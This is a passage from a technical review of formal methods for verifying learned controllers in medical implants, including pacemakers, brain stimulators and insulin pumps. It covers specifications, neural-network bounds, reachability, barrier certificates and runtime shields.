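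The more immediate obstacle is size. Komp lists 33 requirements in English for a dual-chamber pacemaker, and a single automaton combining them all would be too large to build. Dole and colleagues instead ran the separate automata together in simulation and tested two difficult scenarios. Those tests are useful evidence but far from a proof about the whole specification.

One of the scenarios shows a conflict between reasonable requirements that an engineer would not have found by checking each rule separately. In Komp's example, an upper rate limit requires at least 600 milliseconds between a ventricular event and the next ventricular pace. After one ventricular pace, an early ventricular beat falls in the refractory period, so it does not restart the 600 milliseconds. A natural atrial beat then arrives 350 milliseconds after the pace. The AV interval is 200 milliseconds, so the next ventricular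 pace is due at 550, but the device has to delay it until 600. If the VA interval started only with that late pace, the next atrial pace would also be 50 milliseconds late and would break the lower rate limit. Komp solves this by starting the VA interval when the AV interval ends, whether or not the pace has happened.

### Margins instead of verdicts

An automaton that only accepts or rejects a recording does not measure how far the recording is from the limit. Signal temporal logic, which describes how numerical signals may change over time, can also give this distance as a margin. Suppose beats must be at most 1,000 milliseconds apart and a recording has intervals of 940, 985 and 1,010 milliseconds. The margins are 60, 15 and −10 milliseconds. Every interval must meet the limit, so the recording gets the smallest margin, −10, and fails because it is negative.

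For a rule that has to hold only at some point within a time limit, the score is the largest margin. If beta power must fall below 2 units within five seconds and the readings are 2.6, 2.3 and 1.9, the margins are −0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. The score is therefore 0.1, and the recording barely passes. Engineers can use such scores to search for the simulated patients in whom a controller comes closest to failing.

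The score doesn't show how often a rule is broken, since one late beat and a thousand equally late beats both give −10. Margins in different units also can't be compared meaningfully. If one rule is met by 15 milliseconds and another by 0.2 milliamps, the smallest margin is 0.2 only because of the choice of units. A beat that is 10 milliseconds late fails the rule, even though a patient would be unlikely to notice it. Komp adds that signal temporal logic has no convenient way to count events in a window or total the time a condition has held, which he chose duration calculus to do.

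### Turning a specification into a reward

Whether a pace is correct depends on how long ago the last beat was, so a reward based only on the present moment cannot distinguish correct paces from incorrect ones. A reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks the history of events during training and issues rewards based on it, solves this problem. The counting automaton for the lower rate becomes a reward machine if it issues +1 for a pace at the tenth tick and −1 whenever it reaches the error state.

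The automaton used to train a policy can also test it afterwards, but the test will not catch mistakes the policy learned from the automaton.

Komp accepts a more basic objection, that training a policy to copy the automaton achieves little if the requirements fix the correct action at every tick, because engineers could install the automaton itself as the pacemaker's controller. Learning becomes useful where the requirements allow more than one action, or where nobody has managed to write them down.

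Komp and colleagues explored the second possibility with the learned reward described earlier. They argue that heart-rhythm specialists find it much easier to spot a mistake in a recording than to write a formula that rules it out. Learning from labelled recordings would also remove a step in which an engineer could misunderstand a doctor.

Their 11,000 simulated traces comprised 5,000 good ones and 6,000 with a missing or extra pace at a random point. For complete AV block, in which no signal gets from the atria to the ventricles, they included only faulty traces, because the good ones would all have been identical. The team compared an LSTM network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, with a transformer, which weighs all parts of the sequence against each other. Each network took between 20 and 100 past actions as input and had to evaluate the next one.

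The measure was the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and drops with false alarms and missed cases. The LSTM scored 0.95 to 0.96. The transformer scored 0.85 with the shortest history and 0.78 with the longest.

The pacemakers trained on these imperfect rewards did surprisingly well. In the paper's test, a trained policy delivered 10,735 paces across six heart conditions with none wrong or missing. (The paper puts the test at 350,000 steps, but its six runs add up to 300,000.) Even the policies trained with the transformer's rewards had the same state diagram as the others. The policies probably did well because training averages over many judgements, so scattered errors cancel out and the correct action still receives more reward. Errors that recur in a particular situation would not cancel out, and the policy would learn them.

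Those errors are no longer tolerable when the classifier has to serve as the specification. An F1 score of 0.95 on roughly balanced data corresponds to about one wrong judgement in 20. Suppose a good pacemaker makes one mistake in 100,000 actions. If the classifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct actions, it raises about 5,000 false alarms for each real mistake, and it may miss the real one. Proving that a policy always agrees with the classifier would not solve this, because the policy would then share the classifier's errors. Komp and colleagues claim no safety guarantee. They checked the finished pacemaker against properties taken from the Boston Scientific text, so they still needed a written specification.

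Learning from clinicians also remains untested, since the good examples came from an automaton. The public recordings the team considered were mostly signals from the body surface, or raw signals from inside the heart that a pacemaker would first have to filter. The experiment shows that a network can recover known rules from thousands of examples. Doctors would supply fewer examples, sometimes disagree about them, and rarely see the unusual rhythms that matter most. Their labels might be more useful for testing a written formula, because any disagreement between a doctor and the formula about a recording would mean that one of them needs correcting.

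### Letting a language model write the formula

Language models offer another way to avoid writing logic by hand. Komp tried this in 2024 on cataract surgery, not on an implant. He gave ChatGPT 4.0 two ophthalmologists' description of the operation, some recorded sequences of surgical tools and example formulas, and asked for a formula describing correct tool use.

The answer looked plausible but had several errors. It began with "always", as if the operation started again at every step. It could not represent two tools in use at once, although one pair of forceps holds the eye steady through much of the procedure. It also said "if the surgeon uses the forceps or a certain knife, then the following steps come next". An "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so an operation with neither tool would satisfy the formula. A pacemaker that never paces can satisfy a requirement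 with the same kind of flaw.

A repair program then compared the formula with the recorded sequences and fixed the misplaced "always". It could only swap logical operators, so it could not restore a requirement that the model had left out. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and a current one might avoid these errors, but someone would still have to confirm that the formula matches what the doctors meant. A human translation is not a safe standard either, because Komp cites a study in which even experienced practitioners made mistakes when turning English into logic.

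### Is anything missing?

No program can prove that a specification covers everything a patient needs, because it would need a full list of those needs for comparison. Engineers can look for signs of a gap by checking whether a device that does nothing would pass, or whether some combination of state and event has no rule. They can also plant errors in correct recordings and check whether the altered recordings violate the specification. Komp and colleagues' 6,000 bad traces would suit this test well.

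These checks cover only the signals included in the specification. If the formulas include only heartbeats and pacing pulses, nobody can write a rule about an electrode that has shifted so that its pulses no longer make the heart contract. Someone with medical knowledge has to notice that a signal is missing, and the device has to be able to measure it.

Comfort, for example, is a need that a pacemaker has no signal to measure. In one form of heart block, every third ventricular beat is missing. A standard pacemaker supplies it, but after a fixed delay that can be noticeably longer than the patient's own, so the patient feels an uneven rhythm. Dole and colleagues relaxed the timing rule so that a learned policy could pace earlier, and rewarded it for matching the natural rhythm of a simulated heart. A safeguard blocked forbidden paces. The reward is precise and easy to check, but tests on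 a simulated heart cannot show whether patients would find the result more comfortable.

Mood and gait raise the same difficulty in brain stimulation. A requirement that a patient's depression score not rise by more than five points in six months is easy to write as a formula but hard to check. The score comes from a questionnaire every few weeks, while the controller may change its settings every second, and a bereavement can change the score as much as the stimulator does. Sensors can measure step length or count how often a patient's feet seem stuck to the floor, but a value that is safe for one patient may indicate a bad day for another. Long-term benefit is even harder to check because it emerges over years, and the bounded traces that make pacing tractable would end long before it appeared.

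Pacing suits formal methods unusually well because a heartbeat is a distinct event that the device can sense, a successful pace produces a contraction almost at once, and cardiologists broadly agree on when a beat is overdue. Brain stimulation has no equally clear sign that treatment is needed. Beta activity is the best-established feedback signal for Parkinson's disease, but researchers still debate how well it represents a patient's condition. It tracks stiffness and slowness better than tremor, and it drops when a person moves, so a low reading does not necessarily mean the treatment is working.

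Engineers can write exact rules for a brain stimulator. For example, the amplitude must stay within the clinician's limits, and the device must return to a fixed setting if it loses the signal. Other rules can set electrical limits that protect tissue, or require the amplitude to rise whenever beta power stays above a threshold for two seconds. The beta rule describes the controller's behaviour but not the patient's symptoms, so a stimulator could follow it perfectly without helping someone whose tremor has little to do with beta activity.

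## Can the behaviour of a learned controller be proved?

Engineers can prove how a learned controller behaves if it is small enough and they accept a mathematical model in place of the patient. Such a proof covers even sequences of heartbeats too rare for random testing to produce. Model checking of hand-written pacemaker software provides the baseline a neural network would have to match.

### A proof about a hand-written pacemaker

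*Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker* (Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, 2012) models a pacemaker as five timed automata and connects it to a random heart model, in which each chamber can produce a natural beat at any moment after the last beat or pace. UPPAAL, a verification program for timed automata, then explored every possible behaviour of the two together. There are infinitely many possible timings, but the automata compare their clocks with only a few constants, so UPPAAL can group timings that lead to the same behaviour and check each group once.

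The proof shows that, in this model, at most 1,000 milliseconds pass between ventricular events and the device never paces the ventricle within 400 milliseconds of one. The failure rate in the model is therefore zero, whereas testing would take about 3 billion beats without a failure to bound the rate at one in a billion.

The proof covers one set of timer values, because checking every combination that a clinician could program was infeasible. A pacing pulse counts as a ventricular event even if the heart doesn't contract, so a shifted electrode would violate neither limit. The proof also applies only to the automata, so the code and circuits of a real device need separate evidence.

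A dual-chamber pacemaker follows the atria, so when they beat abnormally fast, it drives the ventricles too fast. Commercial devices therefore stop following the atria until the fast rhythm ends. When Jiang and colleagues added this mode switch, UPPAAL found a sequence that violated the lower rate limit. During the fast rhythm, the device times the next ventricular pace from the last ventricular event. When the rhythm ends, another timer takes over and counts 150 milliseconds from the last atrial event. If that atrial event comes 990 milliseconds after the last ventricular one, the pace arrives at 1,140 milliseconds instead of 1,000. UPPAAL also found that the switch might never happen, because the blanking period can hide an atrial beat and make two fast intervals look like one slow one.

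The heart model was initially too simple to reveal another danger, endless-loop tachycardia. In this loop, a ventricular beat travels backwards to the atria, the pacemaker senses it as a natural atrial beat and paces the ventricle, and the paced beat travels backwards too. A healthy heart can then race at the upper rate limit without breaking either of the proved limits. When the team searched for the loop in a model of a healthy heart, they found nothing, because ventricular beats in the model could not cause atrial ones. The loop appeared once they added that connection. They then used UPPAAL to prove that a simplified version of a commercial countermeasure ends it.

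### Bounding a network's output

A model checker can follow both outcomes each time a timer compares its clock with a constant. A neural network has no such short list of cases. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes each sum through a simple function, often max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. Because the inputs are real numbers, a verifier can't try them all, so it computes bounds on the network's output that hold for a whole range of inputs.

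Take a toy stimulator with one input x, a brain signal scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

u = 2 + h₁ + h₂

The output current u must never exceed 3.5 mA. The simplest way to prove this is to propagate an interval through the network one operation at a time.

| Input x | h₁ | h₂ | Current u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
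| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 2 to 3.5 |

Over the full input range, the verifier's bound is 4 mA, which is too high to prove that the current stays within the 3.5 mA limit, even though the current never exceeds 3 mA. The bound is loose because it adds h₁ = 1, which happens only at x = 1, to h₂ = 1, which happens only at x = 0. If the verifier splits the input range at 0.5, the bound for each half is 3.5 mA, which proves the limit. This is still 0.5 mA above the true maximum, so proving a stricter limit of 3.25 mA would take another split.

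Splitting takes little computation with one input, but halving each of 36 inputs once produces about 69 billion boxes. Verifiers therefore split only where the bounds are too loose. They can also split on the neurons by treating each as on or off, which gives the exact maximum of 3 in the toy network. With 40 neurons there are about a trillion on-off patterns. A good verifier rules out most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so no known method can solve every case in a practical amount of time.

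The same splitting works for a pacing network, which has to choose between actions. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) uses it to find the regions in which a policy always takes the same action. For a pacemaker, the verifier could bound the score for waiting minus the score for pacing over a box of inputs. If the whole interval is below zero, the device paces everywhere in that box, and if the interval contains zero, the verifier splits the box. The splitting could continue for a long time where the two scores are nearly equal.

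An engineer could avoid having to verify the network in the toy example by capping the current at 3.5 mA after the network, much as Nguyen and colleagues capped their DBS settings. Verification is worth the effort for requirements that no cap can enforce, such as pacing at the right moment.

### A glucose predictor under proof

Some medical evidence comes from body-worn insulin pumps. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, verified a network that predicts blood glucose up to half an hour ahead. A separate algorithm would set the dose. The network has 36 inputs, covering an hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals, and about 400 weights in layers of 8, 8 and 6 neurons. On simulated patients, its typical error was 3 mg/dL, within the 12 mg/dL that the team allowed.

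The team then tried to prove that the network's predictions are consistent with basic physiology, for example that predicted glucose never jumps by more than 40 mg/dL in five minutes. Every property failed when the inputs could take any value within the range of the data. Some failures may involve combinations of readings, doses and meals that no patient would produce, because the ranges limited each input separately. But the results also show that a small average error is weak evidence about the worst case.

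Some proofs succeeded after the team narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. For instance, if all past readings are between 109 and 180 mg/dL, the prediction never jumps by more than 20 mg/dL. This covers a patient whose glucose was in the normal range throughout the past hour, but not one with low glucose, where a wrong prediction could be deadly. Widening a range slightly could also make a property fail. After one particular meal, the network always predicted more than 200 mg/dL if every past reading was exactly 180, but this property failed when the readings could vary between 180 and 183.

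Bagheri and colleagues repeated the checks on a network with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers, or about 13,000 weights. It satisfied some properties that the small network violated, and violated one that the small network satisfied, so proving a property for one network doesn't prove it for another trained for the same task. Most checks were quick, but the proof for readings between 109 and 180 took 16 days, and the DBS network of Nguyen and colleagues is even larger.

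The number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Bacci lists verifiers that could handle thousands of neurons by 2021, but much of that research is about image classifiers, where the aim is usually to check whether a tiny change to one picture can alter its label. A controller has to be right over a much larger range of inputs, and each output affects the next input.

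### The controller and the body together

A proof that the current stays below 3.5 mA covers only the controller's output, not how that current affects the patient. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) distinguishes such open-loop checks from closed-loop ones, which cover the controller together with the system it acts on. In endless-loop tachycardia, the pacemaker correctly paces after every atrial signal it senses, so checking the pacemaker alone cannot reveal the problem.

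Reachability analysis follows the control loop step by step. It starts from a set of possible patient states, bounds the controller's actions over that set, and uses the patient model to bound the states that can follow. The next step starts from this new set. If no set contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives an algorithm that approximates both the controller and the physical system at every step and limits the number of sets to keep the calculation manageable.

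These approximations can accumulate. Suppose x is how far a brain signal is above its target, and it starts between 1 and 2. The controller applies a correction u = 0.5x, and the patient model is x′ = x − u. The deviation halves at every step, so after ten steps it is at most 0.002. Plain interval analysis treats x and u as unrelated. Since u is between 0.5 and 1, it allows x′ to be anywhere from 0 to 1.5, and after another step anywhere from −0.75 to 1.5. The interval gets 50% wider each time. After ten steps it is almost 58 units wide, so the analysis can't prove that the controller brings the signal close to its target.

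Better methods reduce this growth. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) embeds the whole control loop in a larger system and computes the bounds from that, which keeps more of the system's structure than treating each part separately.

A step-by-step proof covers only the steps it calculates. If a stimulator acts once a second, a proof over 50 steps covers less than a minute. The analysis can stop early if a new set of states lies entirely inside one it has already examined, because no new behaviour can follow and the proof then holds indefinitely. Bacci uses this idea on three standard problems: a bouncing ball, cruise control and balancing a pole. Without grouping states into sets, the amount of computation grows very quickly. In one of his probabilistic tests, listing every state to three decimal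 places required too much computation after six time steps.

A heart with a pacemaker is a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with sudden switches. *Continuous-time Models for System Design and Analysis*, by Alur, Giacobbe and colleagues, uses a dual-chamber pacemaker to illustrate how to model such systems. Whether a hybrid system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, as is the emptiness problem for stopwatch automata. A tool can still prove a particular device safe, but it may also run indefinitely or stop without an answer.

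### Certificates that cover all time

A barrier certificate replaces the step-by-step calculation with a function B that separates safe states from unsafe ones. In *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees*, Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues (2020) require B to be negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. For a device that acts in steps, a state where B is zero or less must also never lead to one where B is positive.

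In the brain-signal example, suppose deviations of 4 or more in either direction are unsafe, and take B(x) = x² − 9. B is at most −5 for starting values between 1 and 2, and at least 7 for unsafe values. The last condition requires that any deviation between −3 and 3 leads to another in that range, which is true because each step halves the deviation. Even plain interval arithmetic can prove this if the range is split at zero. For x between 0 and 3, it gives a next value between −1.5 and 3, and the negative half is symmetric. Checking a single step therefore covers all future steps, although the same arithmetic was too crude to be useful when applied over ten steps.

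A barrier can't show that the treatment works, so engineers use a Lyapunov function for that. This function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system runs. Here x² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. A controller that did nothing would leave x unchanged, which would satisfy the barrier conditions but not the requirement that the Lyapunov function decrease.

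Finding a suitable barrier function is the hard part. Deshmukh and colleagues start from a candidate barrier and penalize the network during training when it violates the barrier conditions. A solver then searches for a state where the conditions fail, and if it finds one, they add it to the training set and train again. The method assumes a precise model of the controlled system, and for some barriers no controller can meet the conditions. For example, a pacemaker can only add beats, so no pacing policy could satisfy a barrier that requires a naturally racing heart to stay below 150 beats a minute.

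Engineers may have to simplify a problem a great deal before they can prove how a learned controller behaves. For example, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained a network to dock one spacecraft with another, a task with only four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. They cut the network's two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20 and started the craft within 5 metres of its target instead of 150. They could then prove by k-induction that the craft eventually docks. This method shows that a property that has held for k steps in a row must also hold at the next. A certificate-based method also produced a provably safe controller for the task, but several reachability methods failed.

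The patient's body is harder to analyse than the controller. *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, uses a diabetes simulator with ten state variables and more than 40 parameters per patient. Its controller, for a body-worn pump, uses three small neural networks, each with two hidden layers. One predicts the average glucose level 30 minutes ahead, and the other two predict a high and a low value. The controller encodes the networks exactly, with an on-off variable for each neuron. An optimizer then looks for insulin doses that keep the low prediction above 70 mg/dL and the high prediction below 210 mg/dL.

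The optimizer can guarantee the networks' predictions but not the patient's actual glucose. By design, the true value may fall below the low prediction up to 20% of the time, because a stricter network predicted too poorly to be useful. In the tests based on clinical data, about 6% of the optimizations had no solution, and the controller fell back to giving no insulin. The safety evidence comes from 2,580 simulations, in which glucose was in range about 73% of the time and 2% of runs ended in low glucose. These results are reasonable for an early design, but they do not prove how the loop will behave.

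The learned pacemaker of Komp and colleagues and the DBS network of Nguyen and colleagues have the same limitation.

### Guarantees with a probability attached

Engineers can handle larger systems if they accept a small chance of failure. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) trains a policy by making random changes to its weights and moving towards those that score better. It then tests the policy on randomly drawn scenarios, adds any that the policy fails to the training set, and repeats the cycle until a policy passes.

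A policy that passes is certified, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, to have a probability of at most ε of violating the requirements in a new scenario. Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1% and required well over 1,000 runs. For a single test of a fixed policy, the arithmetic behind the rule of three gives 459 runs without a failure, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01.

The method worked on simulated robots, including a humanoid that has to walk without falling. The team also ran a safety-only version of the test on 25 ready-made policies from a public library of standard RL algorithms, and 19 failed.

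But the certificate allows a violation in 1% of scenarios, so it does not support the paper's claim that the humanoid never falls. If a scenario were one day with a pacemaker, the same certificate would allow failures on three or four days a year. The certificate also depends on the simulator drawing each scenario as often as it occurs in patients. Sampling cannot cover every behaviour, so the result is closer to a well-designed test than to the formal verification the paper claims.

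UPPAAL can also do this kind of sampling. *Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop Systems with UPPAAL SMC* (Bernardeschi, Cococcioni and Pagani, 2026) connects it to PyTorch, a common neural-network library, so that a trained network can control timed automata with random timing. A team could use this to test a neural pacing policy on heart models like the one in the 2012 proof, but the result would again be statistical.

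Other methods prove a bound on the probability of failure without sampling. They look for a function, called a supermartingale, that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. If its value starts at 0.01, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Abate, Edwards and colleagues train neural networks to represent these functions and use counterexamples to correct them. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) learn both such a function and the controller for systems with continuous random disturbances. They still describe meeting the conditions everywhere, not just at the training points, as a major challenge.

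### Policies small enough to check completely

If a policy is a table, a program can look up its action in every state and follow every transition in the patient model. Komp's single-chamber pacemakers were small enough to check this way. The check is exact for the patient model, but the table grows quickly with finer clocks and more signals.

A decision tree can handle continuous signals by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether beta power is above a threshold. Each path through the tests ends in an action. A tree with 50 endings divides the inputs into 50 regions with one action each, so the verifier doesn't have to estimate what the policy will do, though it still has to bound the body's response. The dual-threshold rule in Percept is a tree whose three endings raise, hold or lower the amplitude. Engineers could also train a tree to imitate a network. The proof would then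 apply to the tree, so the implant would have to run the tree even if the network performed better.

Some networks can be checked the same way. Suppose a pacing network's input is only the last 20 clock ticks, each with one of three possible events. There are about 3.5 billion such inputs, which a computer could check in about an hour at a million a second. With 100 ticks there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ inputs, too many to check exhaustively.

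### When the patient differs from the model

A proof of a controller's behaviour, like a simulation, applies only to the patient model, so a cardiologist could accept the proof and still refuse the device if they doubt that the model represents real patients.

One reply is to prove the property for a whole set of models. In the brain-signal example, suppose the correction works k times as strongly as expected, so that x′ = x − ku. The deviation is then multiplied by 1 − 0.5k at each step. If it starts between −3 and 3, it stays in that range as long as k is between 0 and 4, even if k changes from one step to the next. A single proof therefore covers all patients from those who don't respond at all to those who respond four times as strongly as expected. It doesn't cover a patient with k = 5, in whom a deviation of 2 becomes −3 and then 4.5, which is unsafe.

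The random heart in the 2012 proof is a very large set of this kind, since its natural beats can come at any time. But a set that allows almost everything can support only weak claims. To prove that a pacemaker doesn't drive a healthy heart too fast, engineers have to define what a healthy heart does, and each added detail may exclude a real patient. In *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues say the biggest challenge is making the model complex enough to express the medical requirement and general enough to cover every possible input. *High Confidence Medical Device Software Development* arranges heart models in a tree of abstractions and treats validating the patient model as a separate task. Brain stimulation needs wider sets, which make the bounds looser, because researchers know less about how symptoms respond to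 each pulse.

Engineers can also have the device check the proof's assumptions while it runs. A stimulator can compare the correction it applied with the resulting change in the signal, so it could estimate k and stop using the policy if k came close to 4. Many pacemakers already test whether their pulses make the heart contract. Other assumptions are harder to check, because a change in the patient may not affect any signal the implant can measure. The device may also detect a broken assumption only after the policy has acted on it, so the controller that takes over has to be safe without that assumption.

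## Can a runtime safeguard make an unproven controller safe?

A runtime safeguard runs alongside the learned controller and blocks or corrects the controller's dangerous actions. Engineers then have to prove that the safeguard works, which can be much easier than proving anything about the controller. The guarantee covers only the requirements built into the safeguard, and it fails if the device misreads the patient's condition or the safeguard intervenes too late.

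### Four kinds of safeguard

An output limit in the firmware, the software built into the device, caps every pulse or dose. *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* (Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple example for a body-worn insulin pump. Every five minutes, the controller calculates an insulin rate from glucose readings and the insulin still active in the body. The pump delivers nothing if the result is negative and never exceeds a fixed maximum, however wrong the calculation is. The amplitude limits in Percept work the same way. But a cap does not control when a pulse or dose is delivered, and it can hide a faulty policy from testers because the output always looks acceptable.

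A runtime monitor checks the running device against a specification and raises an alarm if the device violates it. The alarm helps only if there is time to respond. A low-glucose alarm can wake a patient in time to eat, but an alarm about missing heartbeats may come after the patient has fainted.

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, here the learned policy, normally runs the device, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when the system nears an unsafe state. The learned policy has no influence until the device switches back to it.

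A shield intervenes one action at a time. It blocks unsafe actions and leaves the choice among the safe ones to the policy.

### How engineers build a shield

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces shields to a 2015 paper on safety games, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies them to RL. To build a shield, engineers combine a specification and a simplified model of the environment, which for a pacemaker is the heart, into a game. In each round, the heart either beats or doesn't, and the device then chooses an action. The device loses if it ever breaks the specification. Treating the heart as an opponent makes the calculation cover every sequence of beats that the model allows.

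Suppose a single-chamber pacemaker must not pace sooner than 4 ticks after the last ventricular event, and must pace at 10 ticks if no natural beat has come. Its capacitor, which stores the energy for a pulse, takes two ticks to charge, and every pace empties it. At each tick the device can wait, charge or pace. The state of the game is the number of ticks since the last event and the capacitor's charge.

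The algorithm starts with all the states in which the device has not yet broken a rule. It repeatedly removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the device in the set, whatever the heart does next. It first removes the states at tick 10 without a full charge, because the device cannot pace. It then removes the state at tick 9 with an empty capacitor, because one tick of charging isn't enough, even though a natural beat might still come in time. When no more states can be removed, the ones that remain are the winning region, from which the device can always stay safe. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the device in this region.

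| Ticks since last event | Capacitor | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Any | Wait, charge |
| 4 to 7 | Empty or half full | Wait, charge |
| 4 to 9 | Full | Wait, pace |
| 8 | Half full | Wait, charge |
| 8 | Empty | Charge |
| 9 | Half full | Charge |
| 9 | Empty | None: already lost |
| 10 | Full | Pace |

At tick 8 with an empty capacitor, waiting breaks no rule, but the shield blocks it because the device could then no longer guarantee the next pace. A filter that checked each action only against the current rules would allow it. The shield is also no stricter than necessary. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sketches a proof that such a shield allows exactly the actions that preserve the winning region.

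Engineers can put the shield before the policy, where it supplies a list of allowed actions to choose from. They can also put it after the policy, where it forwards safe actions and replaces unsafe ones, as *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes. Komp points out that if the policy earns the reward for the corrected action during training, it learns to keep proposing the unsafe one. Penalizing unsafe proposals discourages this, but only in the conditions that came up in training.

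All of this depends on the heart model. In the 2017 construction, the device also counts as safe once the heart does something the model rules out. That is reasonable in a game, where the device need not handle impossible moves, but a patient whose heart behaves unexpectedly still needs protection. There may be no reliable model for much of the brain. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses unknown environments, but its method still needs a finite model to define the game.

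If the body responds unpredictably, the winning region may be empty because no action is certain to prevent harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead describes a shield that blocks actions whose probability of meeting the specification is too far below the best available. A setting of 0.99, for example, allows any action that keeps at least 99% of the best probability. Small losses can compound, so a policy that used the full allowance at each of 100 decisions could reduce the probability of staying safe to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value.

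### A pacemaker that follows the patient's rhythm

Dole and colleagues used a shield as the safeguard in their simulated heart-block experiment. A standard pacemaker supplied the missing third beat 15 time units after the atrial beat, even when the natural delay was about half that. The learned policy could pace at any time in the AV interval, but the other rules still applied. It could use the last ten AV intervals to match the heart's own rhythm. To imitate daily activity, the simulated heart had a 10% chance of speeding up and a 10% chance of slowing down.

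A short stretch of the run shows the policy working. Natural ventricular beats came at 841 and 866, each 7 units after an atrial beat. After the next atrial beat, at 884, no ventricular beat came at 891, and the policy paced at 893. That made the gap between ventricular beats 27 units, close to the previous gap of 25. A standard pacemaker would have waited until 899, making the gap 33.

The reward caused the two-unit delay because it was designed to give the heart a chance to beat by itself. When the natural delay was 6 units, the policy paced at 9 instead of 8, because a pace at 8 would have broken the upper rate limit. In a similar run in Komp's thesis, 59 natural beats came after 6 units and 30 paces came after 9 units, which is close to the two-to-one ratio expected when every third beat is missing.

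The timeline also shows how unsafe the policy would be without its shield. After many of the atrial beats, the policy output a command to pace the ventricle immediately, in the blanking period, and the shield blocked the pulse. In a patient, such a pulse could make the ventricle contract before it had filled with blood. The device as a whole behaved well, but the policy had not learned when not to pace the ventricle, perhaps because it received no penalty for the blocked attempts.

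The shield is therefore a permanent part of this controller. A year without accidents would not justify removing it, because that record would not show that the policy is safe without the shield. A fault that disabled the shield would also expose the patient to a mistake that the policy makes all the time. Engineers should report how often a shield intervenes, since a device that needs correction every few beats depends on its shield far more than one that needs correction once a month.

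In Komp's version, a standard pacemaker adds another layer of protection. It stays in control of pacing, and the policy can only make a ventricular pace happen earlier. The shield allows the policy to pace only during the AV interval, and only if the pace would respect the rate limits. If the policy never paces, the standard pacemaker paces the heart at the end of the interval, so the patient would still get ordinary treatment if the policy stopped working.

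The experiment is a proof of concept. It used a simple heart model with one disorder and no patient data, and its time units aren't converted to milliseconds. It also leaves open whether the task needs RL, because it compared the controller with standard pacing and not with conventional code written for the same task. Komp argues that such code would have to average the patient's recent intervals and would lag behind changes in heart rate, but the experiment didn't test this. In the stretch above, averaging the last two natural delays and adding two units would also have given a pace at 893.

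### Handing control to a trusted controller

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tested a Simplex-style switch on a simulated wheeled robot. They trained a neural network to steer through a left turn in an empty area, then added obstacles. Every 0.2 seconds, a program used reachability analysis to bound where the network could take the robot over the next few steps. If that region touched an obstacle, a hand-written avoidance controller took over, and the network regained control when its predicted path was clear.

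The robot avoided single and multiple obstacles. A longer lookahead gave earlier warnings but loosened the bounds, so the backup took over more often than necessary. The backup drove 27% of the time with 10 steps of lookahead and 32% with 30. The longer calculations also risked missing the 0.2-second deadline. Yang and colleagues assumed that the backup controller was safe, but an implant manufacturer would have to show that its backup is safe. They also note that the backup could steer the robot into a state from which the network can't recover.

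Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, give the learned policy more freedom by proving a whole set of actions safe and letting the policy choose among them. One monitor checks that each action belongs to the set, and another checks that the system's last movement matched the physical model used in the proof.

The team tested this on a simulated car that follows another. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary Q-learning produced a policy that crashed from 10,644 of 12,848 starting states. The protected policy never crashed, but from 12,559 of the 12,848 states it braked so much that it lost the car in front. After 100,000 steps, it still lost the car from 12,375. The proof covered only collisions, so a policy could meet its guarantee and still fail to follow the car.

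If the car's movement no longer matches the model, Fulton and Platzer allow the policy to take any action, because the proof can no longer be used to tell which actions are safe. This might help a car get out of an unforeseen situation, but it would be hard to justify in an implant, because engineers can usually provide a hand-written controller to take over.

### Warnings before the limit

Cameron and colleagues argue that body-worn insulin systems must still be monitored in everyday use, because clinical trials may not reveal failures caused by rare events. Their paper mainly covers checks during development, which measure the margin between simulated recordings and a limit. But they suggest that the same margins could give early warning while the pump is running.

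Sensor error makes such a warning less precise. The team allowed for errors of up to 20 mg/dL in either direction. To catch every true glucose level below 70 mg/dL, a monitor would have to raise the alarm at any reading below 90, even though the true level could be nearly 110. Patients may start to ignore an alarm that is often unnecessary.

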